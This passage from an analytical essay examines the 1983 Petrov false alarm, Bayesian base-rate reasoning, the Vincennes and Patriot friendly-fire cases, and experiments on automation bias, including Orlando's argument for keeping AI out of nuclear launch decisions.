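Whether Petrov prevented a war depends mostly on what would have happened if he had endorsed the alarm. According to Podvig, at least three higher levels would have assessed it: the command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces, and then the General Staff. He is certain that someone would have recognised the alarm as false. Even if nobody had, he argues, the General Staff and political leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which readied the nuclear forces to retaliate but did not launch anything. Soviet forces were organised to absorb an attack and then strike back. In the 1980s the military was also working towards an option to launch during an attack, but under both plans it would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

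Blair (2014) held the opposite view, that the Soviet Union had copied the American policy of launching on warning from satellites and radars. Podvig's account seems stronger because he explains the steps between an alarm and a launch, and it fits the limits of the warning equipment, which never covered every direction of attack. But his account describes plans and procedures, which leaders might not have followed if they believed that hundreds of missiles were on their way. Forden, who wrote the 2000 article with Podvig, thought that the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the glare had looked like hundreds of missiles. That article also concedes that the arrangements for authorising a launch in 1983 are unclear.

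Petrov could not have known how his superiors would respond, so his judgement was good even if a mistake would probably have done no harm.

### The arithmetic of a rare event

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows why it was reasonable to disbelieve the alarm. The figures below are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose that the chance of an American attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. The satellites detect 99% of attacks, and on a day without an attack they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm. In 100,000 such days there would be about one real attack, which the satellites would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 101 would therefore be real. As a formula:

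P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%

A detector that misses only one attack in a hundred can thus give 99 false alarms for every real one. The computer's "highest confidence" rating is consistent with this, because such a score usually measures how closely a signal resembles a missile's exhaust, not the chance that a war has started.

The number of missiles reported also affects the odds. If half of all false alarms showed about five missiles but only 1% of real attacks did, a report of about five would be 50 times likelier in a false alarm than in a real attack. The odds of a real attack would then fall by a factor of 50, from about 1:101 to about 1:5,050, or a probability of roughly 0.02%.

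The first step should account for Petrov's distrust of the new system. If Oko raised false alarms ten times as often as assumed, the starting figure would be about 0.1% instead of 1%. The lack of a radar detection would count as evidence only once the radars could have detected a missile. Each further minute without a detection would then lower the odds of an attack.

The result also depends heavily on the political situation. Three weeks before the alarm, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, and Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise would be cover for an invasion. The next table repeats the calculation for a day on which an attack is 100 times more likely, and for a false alarm that shows hundreds of missiles. The second case assumes that such a report is 50 times more likely in a real attack.

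| Chance of attack that day | Alarm alone | Alarm showing 5 missiles | Alarm showing hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.02% | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 2% | 98% |

The last column supports Forden's worry. Petrov reasoned well, but he was also lucky that there weren't more clouds in the wrong place. On a tense night with more such clouds, the same reasoning would have led a careful officer to report an attack that was not happening.

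### Whether designers could have programmed it

The satellites and their software could recognise a bright light of the right kind in the right place, but they had no information about how the United States would begin a nuclear war. Petrov's instructors had told him repeatedly to expect one massive strike. The software seems to have treated each new apparent launch as grounds for a more serious warning, but Petrov compared the five reported launches with the hundreds he had learned to expect and concluded that something was wrong with the system.

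Engineers could have written a rule to do the same. It might have labelled any report of fewer than, say, 20 missiles a probable malfunction until a second source confirmed the attack. The rule would have suited the system's purpose, since Podvig found that the military required the system to detect a large-scale attack but not isolated launches. The engineers would not have had to foresee sunlight on clouds, because the rule is based on what an attack looks like and would apply whatever had caused the error.

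A rule that discounts small numbers of missiles is weak because it assumes the enemy will attack as expected. In January 1995 Russian radar crews tracked a Norwegian research rocket that looked to them like a single American missile fired to blind their radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. If a real attack began that way, both the rule and an officer who reasoned as Petrov did would dismiss the first warning. An enemy who learned of the rule could also exploit it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, see the same weakness in rule-based systems generally. A person can abandon a rule when it stops making sense, if he notices in time.

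Designers can more safely require independent evidence, as the rule of dual phenomenology does. The satellite the Soviet Union added in 1984 provided a similar check, since glare that blinds one satellite will not appear from a very different angle. The Soviet system known as Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", required much stronger confirmation, and sunlight on clouds would not have met its conditions. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once switched on it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, and then tested whether it could still communicate with the leadership. It would pass launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker only if it could not reach them.

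These checks require working equipment. In 2025, posts on Russian strategic nuclear forces reported that Russia seemed to have only three warning satellites left and that this part of its system was "not in good shape". With so few, Russia may at times be unable to check a doubtful launch from a second angle.

Software could also do the Bayesian calculation, probably more consistently than a frightened officer. But someone would still have to estimate the probability of an attack that day, because there is no set of past nuclear attacks from which a machine could learn it. The table shows how much the result changes with that estimate. The officer has no better data, though he may know about current events from the newspapers.

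### Orlando's case for "salvific user error"

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, makes the most direct recent argument from Petrov's example in *Salvific User Error* (*Survival* 68.2, April-May 2026), which the Russian-language news outlet RTVI quotes at length. Orlando starts from the strategists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, for whom deterrence depended on time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation. He thinks all three are closely tied to human involvement. Because machines speed up decisions and carry them out without hesitation, some experts want an AI version of the Dead Hand as warning times shrink, by his estimate to as little as three minutes. Orlando replies that human hesitation has been the real safeguard. He argues that people have averted catastrophe by following common sense over procedure, and that doubt, fear and caution are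 imperfections that help keep deterrence stable. He would use AI for intelligence, data analysis and making systems more reliable, but keep it out of launch decisions.

Orlando's history is weaker than his conclusion. He writes that procedure required Petrov to report the launches, that Petrov did nothing, and that his superiors would "almost certainly" have ordered a launch if he had reported them. Podvig disputes that they would have ordered a launch, and Petrov's own account of his telephone call contradicts the claim that he did nothing. If Forden and colleagues are right that validation was his centre's task, Petrov was doing his job when he rejected the alarm. Orlando's other main example is the Thule radar's false warning in 1960, which was caused by the moon. By his account, the radar station corrected the warning before anyone briefed the president, so that too looks like a check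 that worked.

The Mount Hebo alarm of October 1979 would be a better example for him, because the Pentagon duty officer kept a false alarm from escalating by departing from procedure and not starting a further conference call. But if the missile had been real, the same decision would have kept the defense secretary off the call while the missile was coming down.

An officer who is free to depart from procedure can make both kinds of mistake. He may dismiss the first minutes of a real attack because the alarm looks wrong, or he may act on a false belief of his own. An officer on Petrov's shift who shared his leaders' fear of an invasion could have taken five missiles for the start of one and telephoned to say that the attack was genuine. Orlando counts the times human judgement led to restraint. To show that discretion makes nuclear forces safer, he would also need to know how often it leads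 people to ignore true warnings or confirm false ones.

Petrov's success doesn't show how often people would judge such an alarm correctly. Suppose that only one duty officer in 20 would have done so. There would still have been a 5% chance that such an officer was on shift, so a single good outcome is compatible with almost any rate of human success. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) reports that Petrov himself believed his fellow officers would have reported an attack. If he was right, the outcome depended on who was on duty that night. The historical record is also biased, because nobody would be left to study a false alarm that had ended in nuclear war. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to put many people in Petrov's position, as at least one team has since tried to do in an experiment.

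Orlando's evidence about machines is more dated than his evidence about people. He cites their trouble with the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to screen out bots, and the inability of ChatGPT-4, a system from 2023, to explain its own reasoning. Neither is much of a guide to the systems of 2026. His ending is also in tension with the rest of the article. He suggests that because no state can be sure its rivals will keep AI out of launch decisions, attackers may fear a machine that retaliates without conscience or hesitation, and that this fear would strengthen deterrence. It might well discourage a deliberate attack, but it would not help in a false alarm, when the machine's lack of hesitation is what Orlando fears.

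The Soviet authorities reprimanded Petrov. Chatham House writes that this was for not following protocol, while Sweeney says it was for errors in his logbook. Petrov thought the investigators wanted a scapegoat so that nobody would have to admit that the military had rushed a faulty system into service. Engineers later changed Oko's hardware and software to filter out such reflections. But a reprimand gives the next duty officer a reason to forward whatever the computer reports, and an officer who does that adds no protection against its mistakes.

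## Two air-defence failures: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

Air-defence crews face a decision much like Petrov's. They have a few minutes, sometimes less, to judge from a radar track whether an approaching object is hostile. A mistake may kill civilians or their own side's pilots if they fire, or the people they are protecting if they don't. Air defence is the closest comparison to nuclear warning with a well-documented history of failure, because crews have had to make this decision in combat, and investigators have sometimes been able to check people's accounts against the machine's recordings.

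Air defence differs from nuclear warning in two large ways. An air-defence crew can fire on its own judgement, while a nuclear warning crew can only report to its superiors. Real attacks are also far more common in air defence. Iranian aircraft and warships had attacked shipping in the Persian Gulf 187 times in the four years before the Vincennes case, so a crew there had much better reason to believe a warning than any nuclear warning crew has had.

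### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and missiles, recorded the airliner's whole flight. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the Aegis tapes with the crew's testimony in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

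The radar detected the airliner just after take-off, 47 nautical miles away. Seven minutes later Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key. He had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, but General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, estimated that Rogers effectively had under a minute to decide.

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
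|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing all the way, to 12,950 feet at missile launch | Descending; the ship's message that day gave 7,800 feet |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder code | Mode III 6760 only | Mode II 1100 and Mode III 6675 |
| Type of aircraft | No finding | F-14 fighter |

A transponder answers a radio query with a code. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. American intelligence had linked Mode II code 1100 to Iranian F-14s, but the Airbus had no Mode II equipment.

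The false code probably came from another aircraft. An operator selected the airliner on a separate transponder readout as it left the runway, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The readout had to be moved by hand to follow an aircraft, so it kept querying the area around the airfield. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals a long way that morning, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered. The operator announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and a colleague labelled the track "F-14" on the large display.

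The altitude error is harder to explain. Reports to the captain were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the rest of the team, began reporting that the plane was descending. He repeated this whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was yelling. His console would have shown a steady climb. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or read out ranges that others mistook for altitudes.

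A change in the airliner's track number may have added to the confusion. Vincennes first called the airliner 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from another ship. A British destroyer later used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. About two minutes before launch, somebody on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and got that aircraft's data, which showed it flying at 448 knots. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft shared the number 4131, but someone could still have read the wrong aircraft's data under the old number.

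Witnesses' memories did little to settle the matter. One supervisor recalled seeing the aircraft at 7,800 feet, but it passed through that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

Some later work describes the disaster as a case of people overruling a machine that was right. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeat the claim in *What is Human in Judgment?* and add that the crew "rejected this output". They use the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias.

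The investigation contradicts this. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this was "still a matter for human judgment". Aegis measured position, height and speed, and logged the transponder code. A person could have inferred from these that an airliner was making a normal climb, but Aegis made no such inference. Standing instructions classed every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and the crew then entered "F-14", so an officer who trusted the label on the screen would have thought the aircraft was a fighter.

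The case is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion. No witness described the crew rejecting an Aegis identification, because Aegis had not made one. The crew had accurate altitude data, but the key decision-makers did not look at it. The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 began when an operator accepted an instrument reading that did not belong to the aircraft he had selected. This is the opposite of algorithm aversion and looks more like a commission error. After the F-14 report, the coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but this did not change his mind.

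### Expectation, stress and the screens

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas the week before, and intelligence had warned of an operation over the Fourth of July weekend. The airliner took off 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable that the operator checked. In the month before the shootdown, American ships issued 150 radio challenges, 125 to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, but ships seldom had cause to challenge them, so a crew would naturally learn to assume that a challenged aircraft was military.

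A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist who studied the testimony suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already believe. This matches the coordinator's behaviour, but the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed and could not test it against other explanations.

The crew also treated the airliner's silence as a sign that it was hostile. Vincennes sent warnings on the military and civil distress frequencies. The briefing for newly arrived ships had said that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military one. The pilot was probably not listening to the civil one, because he was busy with take-off and talking to two control centres. Even if he was, he might not have known that the warnings were meant for him, because they addressed an "unknown aircraft" by course and speed. By the Bayesian reasoning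 that applied to Petrov's alarm, the silence should hardly have changed the odds that the aircraft was a fighter, because an airliner was about as likely not to answer.

The fight with the gunboats made the crew's work harder. One of the ship's two guns jammed, and the ship turned sharply at 30 knots so that the other could fire, which threw books and equipment off the desks. The officer at the main air-defence console had not finished qualifying for the position. In the last minute he repeatedly pressed buttons in the wrong order while the system prompted him to select a weapon.

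Rogers was watching the gunboats on his large screen, which could show an aircraft's course and speed but not its live altitude. The altitude appeared only as a number on smaller displays at individual consoles. Rogers relied on his air-warfare adviser. The adviser had the altitude directly in front of him but passed on the reports of a descent without checking them. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Crist censured an officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the censure withdrawn on Crowe's advice. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, the adviser was the man faulted for failing to verify what he told the captain.

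One officer on Vincennes did say "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged the remark. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two operators took the track for a regular commercial flight. They said they had told the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember being told.

Rogers also asked his superior, the admiral commanding the regional task force, to approve the engagement. The admiral agreed on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first. An operator had called the aircraft a "possible F-14" because of a momentary code, but the admiral was told that it was an inbound Iranian F-14. He had no working live data link to check the identification, so although his approval put a second human in the loop, he knew only what Rogers had told him.

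### Whether the errors decided the outcome

The senior officers disagreed about how much these mistakes mattered. Crowe thought none of them was critical, because even without the false code the aircraft would have been an unidentified track from an airfield that the military used, flying towards the ship and not answering. Crist wrote that the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if his only tactical information had been the Aegis data.

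Crowe's argument is less reassuring than he intended. He wrote that Rogers was entitled to link the aircraft to the gunboats until somebody proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came". If he was right, a correct altitude reading would not have saved the airliner, because it was presumed hostile and its pilot could have done little to disprove that. Crist evidently saw a problem here too, since he ordered a correction to the instruction that classed all tracks from Iran as assumed enemies.

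This presumption of hostility came partly from an earlier failure to treat an attacking aircraft as hostile. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark. Commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules stressing that they need not wait to be shot at before firing. Rules that make a missed attack less likely tend to make a false alarm more dangerous, and Fogarty listed the memory of Stark among the reasons for Rogers's decision. Rogers did show some restraint. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away, partly because it was not emitting a fighter's radar signals.

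### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot, the US Army's counterpart to Aegis, is a radar and missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American fighter in separate incidents, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a battery wrongly tracked another American fighter, which attacked the battery's radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, examined Patriot's performance in a classified report and released a summary.

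Patriot also did its intended job of defending against ballistic missiles. Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system* reports that it engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was protecting. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that it appears to have shot down all nine, and that the Defense Science Board called the system a "substantial success". On those figures, two of the 11 targets it destroyed were friendly aircraft.

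A very accurate system can still produce a ratio like that if friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that batteries watch 20,000 friendly flights and ten hostile missiles, catch every missile, and mistake one friendly flight in 10,000 for a threat. Two of their twelve targets, or one in six, will then be friendly, even though the system is right about 99.99% of friendly flights. A low base rate has the same effect on nuclear warnings, as the arithmetic of Petrov's alarm showed.

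The Army's guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. In this mode the system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless a person stops it. But Kahn and colleagues point out that in some of the 2003 incidents the battery was in semi-automatic mode, in which the system only recommends a target. A person looked at a wrongly identified track and confirmed the shot. Critics of the training said it consisted of "rote drills" rather than practice in judgement, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust the system. One researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues concluded that a semi-automatic system with badly trained operators is in practice fully automatic.

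Better training might not have been enough. According to SpaceNews, the board found that Patriot had too much autonomy, that the systems for telling friend from enemy performed poorly, and that nobody could combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The board wanted troops to play a greater part in choosing targets, but an operator who doubts the machine needs other information to check it against. The Vincennes crew could have read the correct altitude on a nearby console, while a Patriot crew that doubted the machine's identification had much less information available.

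The identification problem was also old. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board called it "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never led to "a robust fix". NORAD's staff had likewise asked for a separate test computer before November 1979 and got one only after the false alarms. People in both organisations knew about the weakness, but neither organisation fixed it before it did harm, and the board was still asking for a Patriot fix two years later.

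### How the Army and the Navy used similar machines

Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems because they offer crews nearly the same choices. With either one, operators can identify tracks themselves or let the software do it, and the software can recommend a target and wait for approval or fire by itself under supervision. The Army preferred automatic operation, whereas the Navy had several trained sailors identify an aircraft, even when the system was in an autonomous mode, and taught them that the equipment could fail. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's doctrine and training can build in a bias towards the machine or towards the person, and that both carry a risk of accidents.

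That is a reasonable conclusion, but the comparison cannot show which approach is safer. It sets one accident in 1988 against three in 2003, without figures for how many tracks each service classified correctly. The tasks also differed, since Army doctrine emphasised ballistic missiles, which leave less time for human judgement than aircraft do. The services' approaches also differed less than the comparison suggests. Although the Navy favoured human judgement, a training manual from 1991, three years after Vincennes, still told crews who were short of time and could not get the correct identification signal that they "must assume that the contact is an enemy", as the study notes.

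### Why neither rule of trust would have worked

A rule to trust the machine might have saved Flight 655 if the crew had trusted the altitude data rather than the label. It would have changed nothing in the Iraq cases where operators confirmed the machine's wrong identification, because they were already trusting the machine. A rule to trust the person could have helped in those cases if the operators had had good grounds for doubt, but on Vincennes human judgement prevailed and was wrong. Both rules also depend on knowing in advance whether the person or the machine is more reliable, which the crews in these cases could not tell.

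Checking the specific fact in dispute would have helped more. If the adviser on Vincennes had taken a few seconds to read the altitude from his own console before repeating the report, he would have seen that the aircraft was climbing. Crowe recommended that officers confirm such reports as the captain nears the point of firing. For Patriot, the equivalent check was a second source of identification from other radars or aircraft. It would have had to be connected before the battle, because no crew could arrange it once a track was closing.

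Fogarty's recommendations would have made the cruiser's errors easier to catch. He asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the transponder query follow the selected aircraft automatically. He also suggested exercises in which some target drones flew like airliners, so that crews would practise holding fire as well as firing. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The case for these changes doesn't depend on whether people or machines are better judges overall.

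Such checks take time, and an enemy can exploit them. The Navy's orders warned that a suicide attack would most likely come from a craft that behaved normally until the last moment, so a captain who waited for clear signs of hostility would have been more exposed to one.

In a nuclear alarm, the president, much like Rogers, would hear other people's conclusions over a voice link while dealing with the rest of a crisis, and would probably not see the sensor data himself. In an intercontinental attack he might have longer to decide than Rogers's three minutes and 40 seconds, but detection, assessment and the conference calls would already have used up part of the 15 to 30 minutes of warning. More officers would also have examined the report first, but they add little protection if each one repeats the last one's conclusion, as the admiral's approval showed. The president could question a report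 that one satellite has detected five heat sources and that no radar could yet have seen them, but he would have nothing to question if the same signal were reported as five incoming missiles.

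## Experiments on automation bias, from cockpits to West Point

The Vincennes and Patriot cases cannot show whether crews in general trust their machines too much, because nobody knows how the same crews would have done without the machines. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by giving an automated aid to only some participants and testing everyone on the same events.

### An aid that caused some errors and prevented more

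In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared students who used a simple flight simulator with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest figures.

Each of the 80 students made eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They spent most of their attention using a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. For half of the students, a computer announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned this group that the computer could be wrong or miss an event, but said the gauges and the map were always right.

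The computer gave a correct prompt for 88 of the 100 events. For six it gave no prompt, so a student who relied on it would make an omission error. For the other six it recommended something that the instruments contradicted, so a student who followed it would make a commission error. The table shows the average number of errors per student, calculated from Skitka's averages.

| Type of event | Number of events | Errors with the aid | Errors without it |
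|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt | 88 | 4.97 | 16.15 |
| No prompt | 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong prompt | 6 | 3.92 | about 0 |
| All events | 100 | 11.33 | 16.32 |

Students with the computer aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. The aided students followed 65% of the wrong prompts, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. On average, they estimated that the aid was about 82% reliable both in announcing events and in recommending the right response. The true figure for each was 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed it.

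Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about cockpit design, and according to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided students "out-performed" the others. They did so on the 12 events where the aid failed, but over all 100 events the aided students made about five fewer errors, because the aid helped so much with the other 88. On these figures, the aid would have had to fail on about 20 events in 100 before it stopped reducing total errors, assuming the students kept trusting it as before.

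A simple total counts every error equally, so it is a poor guide to nuclear warning. An aid that improved thousands of NORAD's routine conferences but misled the crew once, in a crisis, would have an excellent record by this measure.

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit computer displayed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, and afterwards said that the computer's message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not appeared. A crew's account of how it checked a warning is therefore weak evidence that it checked, as the Vincennes investigators also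 found.

### Two people at the same screen

Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether the obvious remedy for automation bias, adding a second person, works. They compared 48 students who worked alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

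Pairs did no better than individuals at noticing unannounced events or rejecting wrong prompts. Across pairs and individuals, the average was 1.85 of six events missed and 3.25 of six wrong prompts followed. If two people each independently missed about 31% of unannounced events, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. An experiment of this size could have overlooked a small benefit from a second person, but probably not one that large. Either the two people tended to miss the same events or each watched less carefully because the other was there.

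The researchers also tried three kinds of instruction. Participants who were told they could check the computer's recommendations against the instruments followed an average of 3.84 wrong prompts. Those told they must check followed 3.31, and those told about automation bias and both types of error followed 2.59. Only the improvement in the third group was statistically significant. Adding the word "Verify" to every prompt had no detectable effect.

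None of these measures reduced omission errors. A wrong prompt gives a person something to check at a particular moment, but nothing draws attention to an event the computer has missed. In nuclear warning, such training might therefore help crews reject false alarms but not help them notice an attack the software failed to report.

Nuclear forces use two-person rules mainly to prevent one person from misusing a weapon or sending an unauthorised order. The crew experiment has no bearing on how well the rules do that, but it suggests that a second officer adds little protection against a mistaken warning unless that officer has separate data. Ideally, the second officer would also reach a judgement before hearing the first officer's.

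The results also raise doubt about one of the fixes made in 1980, when SAC's duty officer was told to compare NORAD's report with data direct from the sensors. Telling the students to verify was not enough. SAC's officers were professionals with a set procedure and separate data lines, so they may well have done better, but only unannounced tests could show whether they actually made the comparison.

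### Why people stop checking

Skitka's basic explanation is that people take the route of least mental effort, and following a computer is easier than watching gauges. This is plausible, but her first experiment gives it only mixed support. The aided students reported as much effort as the others and were no better at keeping their aircraft on the target with the joystick, so any effort they saved on the gauges did not improve their steering.

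Divided attention has better support. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that people monitor automation badly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to both experts and novices, and simple practice does not prevent it. The crew of the Vincennes faced such competing demands when it had to judge a radar track during a gun battle.

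People may also feel that the computer has taken over part of their responsibility. Students who said so made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66), though the feeling may not have caused the errors. Skitka also cites an earlier experiment on "social loafing", the tendency to try less hard in a group. Members of three-person groups made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people who worked alone. She thinks people may treat a computer as another group member.

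The evidence that accountability reduces automation bias is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to make pilots accountable, performance did not change significantly. A rule that names a responsible officer may therefore not make that officer feel responsible enough to check the automation.

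Reliability can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The more accurate aid can still be safer overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that one aid is wrong in 10% of cases and its users catch half of its errors, so errors get through in 5% of cases. A better aid is wrong in only 1% of cases, but its users have grown used to its being right and catch only a fifth of its errors, so errors get through in 0.8% of cases. The better aid's users are nevertheless less likely to catch any particular error, and the same would be largely true of a crew whose warning system had run for years without a false alarm.

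Skitka wanted to know whether people who follow wrong advice have failed to look at the contrary evidence, or have seen it and dismissed it. Across three studies, she gave 200 students written scenarios in which a computer disagreed with traditional gauges. The scenarios gave both readings and stated how reliable each source was. On average, students showed no preference for the computer. She concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to look at the contrary evidence.

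That supports displaying the sensor data as prominently as the software's assessment, much as Fogarty wanted to put altitude on the Vincennes's large screens. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The petty officer on the Vincennes did look at contrary evidence, the second transponder reply, without changing his mind. People reading a scenario at a desk may also weigh evidence more calmly than a crew that thinks it is under attack.

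The scenarios revealed a different bias. In one, either the computer or the gauges showed a nuclear reactor overheating, while the other showed nothing wrong. Students tended to favor a shutdown whichever source showed the overheating, particularly if radiation might otherwise escape. Shutting down a reactor is a precaution, so the closest parallel in nuclear warning is SAC's order to bomber crews to start their engines, rather than a decision to launch. Such precautions do little harm compared with losing the bombers on the ground, but an adversary who sees them may take them for preparations to attack.

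### Nine thousand people and an unidentified aircraft

The flight experiments used scripted prompts rather than AI. Later research has studied newer systems, and *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies. Few experiments have used military tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one of the largest, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city dwellers.

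Participants had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds for each. They then received advice and could change their answer.

The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it, and the advice was either right or wrong. These three variations made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

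People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched most often for the human analyst when the adviser had been through extensive testing, but more often for the AI when testing was still under way.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. Their model predicts that people with the lowest combined score would switch after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a middling score and 16% for those with the highest. They compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They suggest that beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and those who know most strike a better balance.

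The curve is weaker evidence for that reading than it looks. It measures how often people switched answers, whether from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The highest scores were also rare. About three-quarters of the participants scored below 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of more than 9,000 answered both AI quiz questions correctly.

Most participants were also bad at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is more or less guessing has good reason to take the advice of a well-tested system. The experiment supports the claim that reliance on AI varies with familiarity, but it cannot establish which group relied on AI too much.

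### West Point cadets against the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The figures below are from the May 2026 version of their paper. The last three rows cover only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

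| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after any advice | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong, with 95% interval | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

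The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. The estimate in the fourth row, which adjusts for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores, corresponds to odds for cadets about 0.39 times those for the public (95% interval roughly 0.19 to 0.81). The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain, partly because the cadets made only 20 errors of this kind. The paper is also inconsistent about how often people switched overall. Its summary tables give the figures shown here, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, though the cadets switched much less in both.

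Kahn and colleagues had predicted that the cadets would also show less algorithm aversion, but the two groups hardly differed. The measure of aversion is doubtful. The number of rounds in the table is about what one would expect if it covered every easier round with AI advice, including those in which correct advice matched the participant's first answer. Participants who answered correctly and kept their answer after the AI agreed would then count as averse to the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The 45% is therefore not a reliable measure of how much good advice people rejected.

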